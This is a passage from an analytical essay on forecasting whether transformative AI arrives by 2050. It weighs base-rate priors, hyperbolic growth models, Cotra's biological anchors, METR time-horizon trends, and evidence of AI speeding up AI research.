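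Davidson then averaged the versions, giving a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. His central estimates, which Karnofsky used in comparing methods, are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His plausible range for 2100 is 5% to 35%.

These figures imply about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050, if the chance rises steadily between 2036 and 2060. But they date from 2021, and some of that 11% covered years that have now passed. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the figure for 2036 should drop from 8% to 4.6%. The same adjustment lowers the 2050 figure to about 8%.

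### What the starting estimate leaves out

A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, calls the method useless. The reader argues that no clear "first trial" ever took place, and that even if one had, we could infer nothing about later trials from its chance of success.

Davidson has a good answer to part of this. If you set *f* by deciding how likely AGI was in the first 20 or 100 years of research, it makes almost no difference whether you divide those years into months or decades. He also tested versions that require several separate breakthroughs, which makes early success very unlikely. If the chance of AGI in the first century stays the same, these versions give slightly higher estimates for the period after 2020. With *f* at 1/300, requiring 100 independent breakthroughs raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 7%.

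However, that test doesn't account for how many of the breakthroughs have already happened, which is the method's main weakness. It treats 2026 as one more year of failure, just like 1966, even if researchers have solved most of the problem since then. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. After five years of rapid progress, the same omission could easily make them too low.

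The estimates would also barely change if AGI were defined as something somewhat easier or harder to build, because mostly the same past projects would seem comparable. The method therefore can't distinguish between the various milestones called AGI. And it covers only the arrival of AGI, so the chance that AGI has transformed society by 2050 would be even lower.

### "Nothing ever happens"

"Nothing ever happens" is a slogan among people who bet on news events. It means that dramatic predictions rarely come true, so it's safer to bet on things staying as they are. The probability it implies for nothing transformative happening by 2050 depends on how you turn the slogan into a number, even though it sounds nearly certain.

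The simplest base-rate method, Laplace's rule, assumes that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. It gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2050, about three times Davidson's central estimate. Davidson distrusts the rule because it ignores everything else we know. For example, we don't expect a new building that has stood for a month to come down next month, because most buildings last for decades.

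A better version counts how often transformations have happened. If there have been two in the 10,000 years of civilisation, farming and industry, the average rate is 0.02% a year, and the chance of another in 24 years is about 0.5%. But if transformations come from technological progress, we should count progress instead of years. Davidson's upper limit of 1/130 a year, held constant, gives 17% over 24 years. So the same two events support a 99.5% or an 83% chance of no transformation, depending on whether we count years or progress. Counting progress seems more reasonable, because AGI is more likely to be developed now than it was in the Bronze Age.

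Karnofsky considers a more extreme version, aimed at his claim that this may be the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If their future is as long as their past, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He replies that this century is clearly not a random draw, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He accepts that his forecast still needs other evidence, though less of it.

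The slogan's good reputation also comes mostly from short-range bets. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a bet that it won't happen this year will win 99% of the time, but a bet that it won't happen in the next 24 years will win only 79% of the time. We also can't infer from a long winning streak that the yearly chance is close to zero. If the chance of AGI were a constant 1% a year, there would be about a 50% chance of going 70 years without it. At 3% a year, which would make AGI slightly more likely than not by 2050, there would still be a 12% chance.

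It is also hard to decide what "nothing" means. People who expect nothing to happen usually expect the world economy to keep growing by a few per cent a year, as it has for the last two centuries. Over the last ten thousand years, though, growth has generally sped up.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Suppose instead that the rate rises in proportion to the population *N*, because more people have more ideas and better ideas feed more people. The number added each year is then *cN*^2, for some constant *c*. It's easiest to see what happens by following 1/*N*, the inverse of the population. Under this rule 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *c*, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line has to reach zero on some date *T*, and when 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite. The population at time *t* is

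*N* = 1 / (*c*(*T* − *t*))

For example, suppose a population of one billion is growing by 1% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It reaches two billion after 50 years, four billion after 75 and eight billion after 87.5, and it becomes infinite after 100. This is called hyperbolic growth, after the shape of the curve.

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) tested this idea on the world's population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, since animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature, and that a bigger coalition plays better.

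They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and let the data choose the exponent. It came out at 0.99, almost exactly the simple hyperbola:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The date in the formula falls in November 2026, with a statistical error of 5.5 years either way. They named Friday the 13th. For the start of 2000, 26.87 years remain, 26.87^0.99 is 26.0, and 179 billion divided by 26.0 is 6.9 billion. The same sum for other years gives:

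| Start of year | Population from the formula | Actual population, approximately | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

The formula's forecast for 2000 was only about 11% too high, which is impressive for a forecast made 40 years earlier. Its forecast for 2020 was more than three times the actual figure. The growth rate it predicted was wrong long before the total was. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The forecast for 2000 was close partly because growth was fast soon after 1960 and the slowdown had not yet had much effect on the total.

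The formula had to fail before 13 November 2026. By the start of 2025 it required the population to grow by 53% a year, which would take more than one birth a year for every woman alive. The acceleration stopped because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more confident that their children would survive. More food and better technology then no longer made the population grow faster, which ended the feedback that had produced the curve.

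Von Foerster and colleagues were partly joking, and wanted to argue for population control. They proposed cutting the average family to a little over two children, which is close to what has happened since. But they also claimed some real predictive power. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used their method to date doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and thought they could date it to within about ten. Their formula fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7%, but it broke down within a few decades, even though they were extending it by only 4% of that period.

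In 2025 Yakovenko revisited the question in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 1,400 years, and then somewhat faster than that. Growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. The curve from 1700 onward reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date, but population has fallen below that curve this century.

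If Yakovenko is right, hyperbolic growth was a phase of about three hundred years and not a law of human history, so we have less reason to expect it to return. He also predicts that population will peak around 2030, about half a century earlier than the United Nations' demographers expect. This prediction comes from fitting another curve to the population totals, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

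### The economy: a curve or a series of steps

World output also grew faster and faster until the twentieth century. For most of that time output and population rose together, because people who produced more food had more surviving children and stayed about as poor as before. The economic record is therefore not independent of the population record, and both stopped accelerating at about the same time.

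In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a series of three growth modes, each of them exponential. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years or so under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every few weeks or months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode would begin within a century.

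Two transitions provide almost no evidence about whether a third would come before or after 2050. If growth followed a smooth hyperbola, it should already be visibly speeding up as the date approaches. But on Hanson's reading, growth comes in steps and stays steady until the next one begins, so decades of growth at 3% are little evidence about whether another step is coming.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a smooth curve to history. He let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and added random shocks, so that plagues, wars and lucky inventions can alter growth for a long time. The model gives a range of dates on which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Karnofsky summarises the report as pointing to explosive growth by 2043 to 2065.

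This model fits recent decades badly. On any hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. If that date is 2047, there were 87 years left in 1960 and there are 21 now, so growth should have become about four times as fast. Instead, world growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3%. The mismatch has lasted sixty years, which is too long to attribute to random shocks, and falling birth rates are a known cause. I don't think 2047 is a credible forecast unless something replaces the missing population growth. Karnofsky doesn't treat it as one either. He uses it to argue that the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a "blip" in a much longer acceleration, and that explosive growth is therefore less outlandish than it sounds.

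### If AI does the research

AI could replace the missing population growth in an old feedback loop. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output supported more people. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines have not restored it, because a machine like a tractor can replace farm workers but can't invent a better tractor. AI that could do research would restore it, because people could spend extra output on more computers to run the AI, which would produce more ideas.

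A standard equation from growth economics makes this more exact. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take it from a working paper by Chan and colleagues on automated AI research. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research effort, software improves at the rate

*A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grows by a steady percentage each year, so in the long run does *A*. But if AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* gives a rate proportional to

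*A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

The type of growth depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. When *r* is above 1, additional research effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The exponent is then above 1, and the formula reaches infinity on a finite date, as the population formula did. When *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, and when *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

Chan and colleagues' central estimate of *r* is about 1.4. At that value, if software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, the next two doublings take about 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take 19 months. They take this as the point where the model stops applying, since physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1. They also report an estimate of *r* with a 90% range from 0.7 to 2.1, so the feedback may be too weak to produce an explosion.

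Li and colleagues add chance to this model. Improvements arrive at random moments, more often as the software gets better, and each one multiplies its quality by some factor. They prove that randomness makes no difference to whether there is an explosion, which still depends only on *r*, but it turns the date into a range. The width of the range depends on whether progress comes in small or large pieces:

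| Each improvement raises quality by | Average time to the explosion | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

Waiting for a clearer signal might not help much. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement immediately and must tell an explosion from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement raises quality by 1%, the observer can decide after about seven months, with ten months to spare. If each improvement doubles quality, the observer needs about 17 months on average and has less than two to spare. Real observers see far less. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and point out that this figure is not enough to determine *r*.

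They also show that software quality never becomes infinite if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can help with research, however short the delay. It can still grow far faster than exponentially. With a three-month delay, the *logarithm* of software quality doubles about every six months. So proving that a mathematical singularity is impossible would not rule out extremely fast change.

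Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The model covers only software and leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Better software might not produce explosive growth in the wider economy, because factories, energy supplies and other bottlenecks could hold output back.

The model also begins when AI takes over all the research, and doesn't predict when that will happen. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the long-run growth record to date transformative AI. If growth can accelerate again only once AI does the research, the date of the acceleration depends on when AI becomes able to do it, which can't be found by extending a growth curve from ancient Egypt.

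Whether a software explosion happens by 2050 depends more on *r* and when AI takes over the research than on the explosion's exact speed. Li and colleagues try a spread of values for *r* that matches the 90% range above. With that spread, there is a 74% chance that *r* is above 1 and, if it is, a 93% chance that the explosion comes within ten years, which makes the combined chance about 69%. On those assumptions, if AI took over all AI research by the end of 2040, there would be a 31% chance of no software explosion by the end of 2050, mostly because *r* might be too low for one ever to happen.

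## Projecting from computing power and AI capabilities

Trends in computing power and AI capabilities might show when AI will be able to take over AI research. Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then work out when someone could afford it. In 2020, this method gave a median date near 2050. Others measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people, and extend the trend to tasks that take a year. At the pace of late 2026, AI systems would reach that length in about 2029. Both forecasts depend on a guess about how much computation, or how long a task, is enough.

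### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast from computing power is a draft report of more than 200 pages that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She asked in which year an AI project might first be able to afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would count as transformative AI once people ran many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her method, which has four inputs:

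- the training compute that such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020
- how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount
- how quickly computing gets cheaper
- how much a project would be willing to spend.

Algorithms, prices and spending all have past trends that she could extend. The amount of computation has none, because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. That question has several possible answers, which she called anchors, and she gave each a weight:

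| Anchor | What the estimate counts | Median (calculations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
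| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these amounts are much too small.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The anchor also required so little computing power that it implied a fair chance that a system the size of AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*, was already transformative.

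The neural network anchors depend on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made a model better or worse. This might be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but months for learning to plan research projects. Training compute rises with the horizon, so the long-horizon estimate is 100,000 times the short-horizon one. Cotra called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

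On the affordability side, she assumed that:

- better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years
- the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

A rough calculation from these numbers gives a date near mid-century. In 2020, by Cotra's estimate, a dollar bought 10^17 calculations, so the medium-horizon amount, 3 × 10^34, would have cost $300,000 trillion. The spending limit, one per cent of American GDP, was about $200 billion, so the cost had to fall by a factor of 1.5 million, or 20.5 halvings. If prices and algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, together they halve it every 15 months, and 20.5 halvings take just under 26 years. A project could then afford the model in about 2046, if spending had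 reached its limit by that time. If the requirement is a thousand times larger, the date is about twelve years later.

With all the anchors combined, the forecast gives about an 8% chance that some project can afford a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. That leaves a 53% chance that none can by 2050. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, though Karnofsky's summary put it at about 2055. Cotra thought the forecast's near-term probabilities were too high, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and its long-term probabilities too low, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

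### From 2050 to 2040

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brings her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years, to 2040. It gives a 35% chance by 2036, up from 15%, and a 60% chance by 2050.

The most important change was that she lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. Suppose people would need ten more years to build an AI that can do science. If they first build AI that makes AI research ten times faster, they will need only one more year.

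A model that only has to do AI research can be smaller and learn from quicker feedback. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need long training horizons to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She now thought this ability could come later, after less flexible coding models had sped up AI research. She also gave separate weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about brain size would be enough. Language models have a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her original short-horizon anchor.

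Cotra revised her forecast partly because she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. At the rates in the calculation above, correcting this alone brings the date forward by about four years. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms than past trends implied. However, she was writing a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models. She took this as a modest reason for later dates.

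A reader pointed out that the new figures imply a sharp drop after 2040 in the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, given that it hasn't already. That chance is about 6% a year between 2036 and 2040, then 2% a year until 2050. Cotra replied that this might be reasonable, because the chance of success is high while spending on training grows quickly. By the 2040s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a model and would struggle to keep multiplying that. On this view, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade.

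### Criticisms, and what happened by 2026

Karnofsky defended biological anchors as the best available way to get a single estimate, but argued that the framework was better at bounding the date than pinpointing it, since this century will probably bring training runs that reach some of the more extreme anchors. Critics doubted both the anchors and the trends. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reviews their objections with six years of hindsight.

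Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, distrusted the comparison with brains and expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten finds that new methods had not replaced the existing ones by 2026, but that he was right to expect earlier dates.

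The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that the anchors had little effect on the forecast, which mainly restated the assumption that computing prices will keep falling. If prices fall for long enough, a project can eventually afford any computing requirement, even that of rerunning evolution. This criticism seems too harsh, because the assumption alone doesn't give a date. But Nostalgebraist also noticed that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had based her estimate of it mostly on one study of image recognition.

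That turned out to be the most damaging mistake. In the study, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years, partly because image recognition has clear benchmarks that researchers can aim at directly. Better algorithms then made computing in frontier AI about three times as effective each year, compared with about 1.3 times under her assumption and 1.7 times at the study's rate. Later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and the image test was an easy one.

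Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending were close. But according to Astral Codex Ten, she and Davidson expected "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Davidson's updated version of her model, published in 2023, added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements, it gave 2030.

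The date from the medium-horizon anchor depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year and everything else stays the same, the date moves from 2046 to about 2030, assuming a project is willing to spend $200 billion on one model by then. With a tenth of that budget, the date would be 2032. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra for treating such rates as single numbers. If she had given each one a range, the forecast would have been less certain and would have given early dates more probability.

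Better data on growth can't show whether the required amount is right, though. GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, took about 10^23 calculations to train. After six years of growth at 10.7 times a year, a leading training run is equivalent to about 10^29 calculations with 2020 algorithms. That already exceeds Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, and the world economy has not been transformed. At the same pace, training runs would pass even the long-horizon amount in the mid-2030s, though limits on chips, power and money could slow growth. If they pass it and still produce nothing transformative, the comparison with the brain will have failed, and the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2050 should fall.

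Under this comparison, a more efficient way to train AI can push the forecast later. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers could train equally capable language models with less computation by using more data relative to model size. Cotra's framework fixes the size of the model, so more data meant more computation and a later date. Readers of her update objected that a more efficient training method should make the forecast earlier.

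### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what the systems can do instead of what went into them. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. If *t* is that time, the curve has the form

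1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, which the AI may finish in minutes.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals:

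| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon ten times its 80% horizon, which makes *b* about 0.6. The same curve implies a 90% horizon of 18 minutes and a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a person a working week. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. An employer who can't check every result would have noticed much less progress than the increase in the 50% horizon suggests.

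The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR needs many tasks that are hard enough for a system to fail in order to locate the point where it fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals around its estimates for the models of the time, but 31 long tasks are still few. For the later Opus 4.6, the top of the interval was more than eleven times the bottom.

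METR replaced its task set again in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some of the new tasks are far longer than any in the old set. METR had to estimate how long these would take a person, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new set can therefore measure longer horizons, but the results depend partly on those estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

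### From hours to a working year

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target horizon, a success rate and a doubling time. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours at an 80% success rate, the horizon has to grow 645-fold from its May 2026 level of about 3.1 hours, which takes 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
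| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | The trend on METR's earlier chart | Mid-2029 |
| 5.6 months | A 2025 projection by Redwood Research | Autumn 2030 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | Late 2031 |
| 30 months | What a date of 2050 requires | 2050 |

The estimates differ mainly because progress sped up in about 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post on the January figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because they had been spending so little on it. Once it takes up a large share of their computing, it can grow only as fast as their total computing, so the post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.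 METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

Earlier projections assumed a slower pace. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days and projected month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years, or 2029. A four-month doubling time from the May 2026 level puts that milestone in spring 2028.

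The length of software tasks that AI can complete would take until 2050 to reach a working year only if the average doubling time were about eight times as long as it is now. A shortage of chips or money could slow the trend a lot without slowing it that much. Sceptics of transformative AI by 2050 therefore have a stronger case if they question whether year-long software tasks are the right target than if they question the trend. AI might do such tasks in 2030 and still not transform anything, if the skill doesn't extend to other work.

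### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes a steady doubling time, so its projections would be too slow if AI systems speed up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic and published its results on 5 November 2026. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

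METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice their estimate for a previous model a few months earlier. The pace of progress only doubled, which suggests that they overestimate the effect or that other things now slow the work. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update had raised the second possibility, arguing that much AI research has to wait for computing power, however many researchers there are. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further acceleration.

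It's hard for outsiders to check these findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that Anthropic redacted some of the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The evidence for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. He writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in ability and no change in the underlying rate. The investigation covered only one company and about one year of faster growth. METR's overall range for the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3 to 3.

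The result was still much higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines time horizons with this feedback. Its model first estimates the effective compute at which AI could fully automate coding. As AI takes over more of the research, effective compute grows faster, which brings the next stage of automation forward. The group forecasts three milestones:

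- An *automated coder* is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

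In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which saves only about 1.6 doublings, or six months.

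With the one-year requirement, extending the trend from Opus 4.6 at four months per doubling gives autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier because his forecast also allows progress to speed up, which can happen because AI automates research or because longer tasks stop being proportionally harder. An AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, in which case each doubling would take less time than the last.

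In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of time horizons "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It isn't clear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. They added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. The programmer estimate extrapolates growth in the speed-up minus one, so if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast now, the next two doublings would make them 2 and then 3 times as fast.

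The METR investigation led to a larger revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic had been about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in development, although the group argues that companies should make one.

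They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
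| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic over the same few months. The earliest date needs particular caution because, three months before, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. When something a model rated so unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and keeping only its most extreme runs doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

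Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date considerably. Forecasters also have little practice at making such predictions. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting models of this kind get no routine independent testing, although they increasingly influence investment and policy. They recommend outside scrutiny like that given to climate models.

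### Whether long software tasks imply general competence

All these dates would be much weaker evidence about a transformation by 2050 if AI were improving only at software. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because it relies on quick feedback about whether the model has succeeded. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that AI can often complete very large software engineering jobs when the results are easy to verify. A long horizon on those jobs is weak evidence of how AI would perform on a problem where even experts take months to find out whether they were right.

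In its November update, METR tested this with tasks that need more judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that AI falls short on open-ended work.

Data from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Over the same months, METR found rapid acceleration at Anthropic. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures as detailed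 as OpenAI's. Progress may differ between the two companies, or a capabilities index may rise quickly while the length of real tasks that AI can complete does not.

But AI may not need these skills at the start. Cotra argued in 2022 that faster AI research could supply them later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect transformative AI to arrive late should revise their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects unaided or automates more than half of AI research.

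But AI research also needs judgement, especially to decide which experiments are worth running. In the model runs that give a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, AI typically already has the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That seems to conflict with METR's finding that none of the AI models it tested could design a useful evaluation. Both could be true, because METR ran its November tests on public models, while the acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased ones. Giving the unreleased models the same evaluation-design task would test this directly.

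## Reading surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Trends in computing power and time horizons give a date only once someone decides how capable AI has to be. Surveys and forecasting panels collect many people's judgements about when it will be capable enough. Their median dates range from 2031 to 2116, and the chance they give to no arrival by 2050 ranges from 37% to about 80%. Some of this variation is real disagreement, and the rest comes from which event people had to forecast, how the organisers worded the question and combined the answers, and who replied.

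### The range of estimates

AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about AGI in two projects. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the results. In its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It asked them about AGI in April and May 2026.

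Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them, and Samotsvety is a small group of experienced forecasters. The table also includes Karnofsky's and Cotra's individual forecasts of transformative AI.

| Forecaster | Asked | Event | Median | Chance of no arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | Over 50% |
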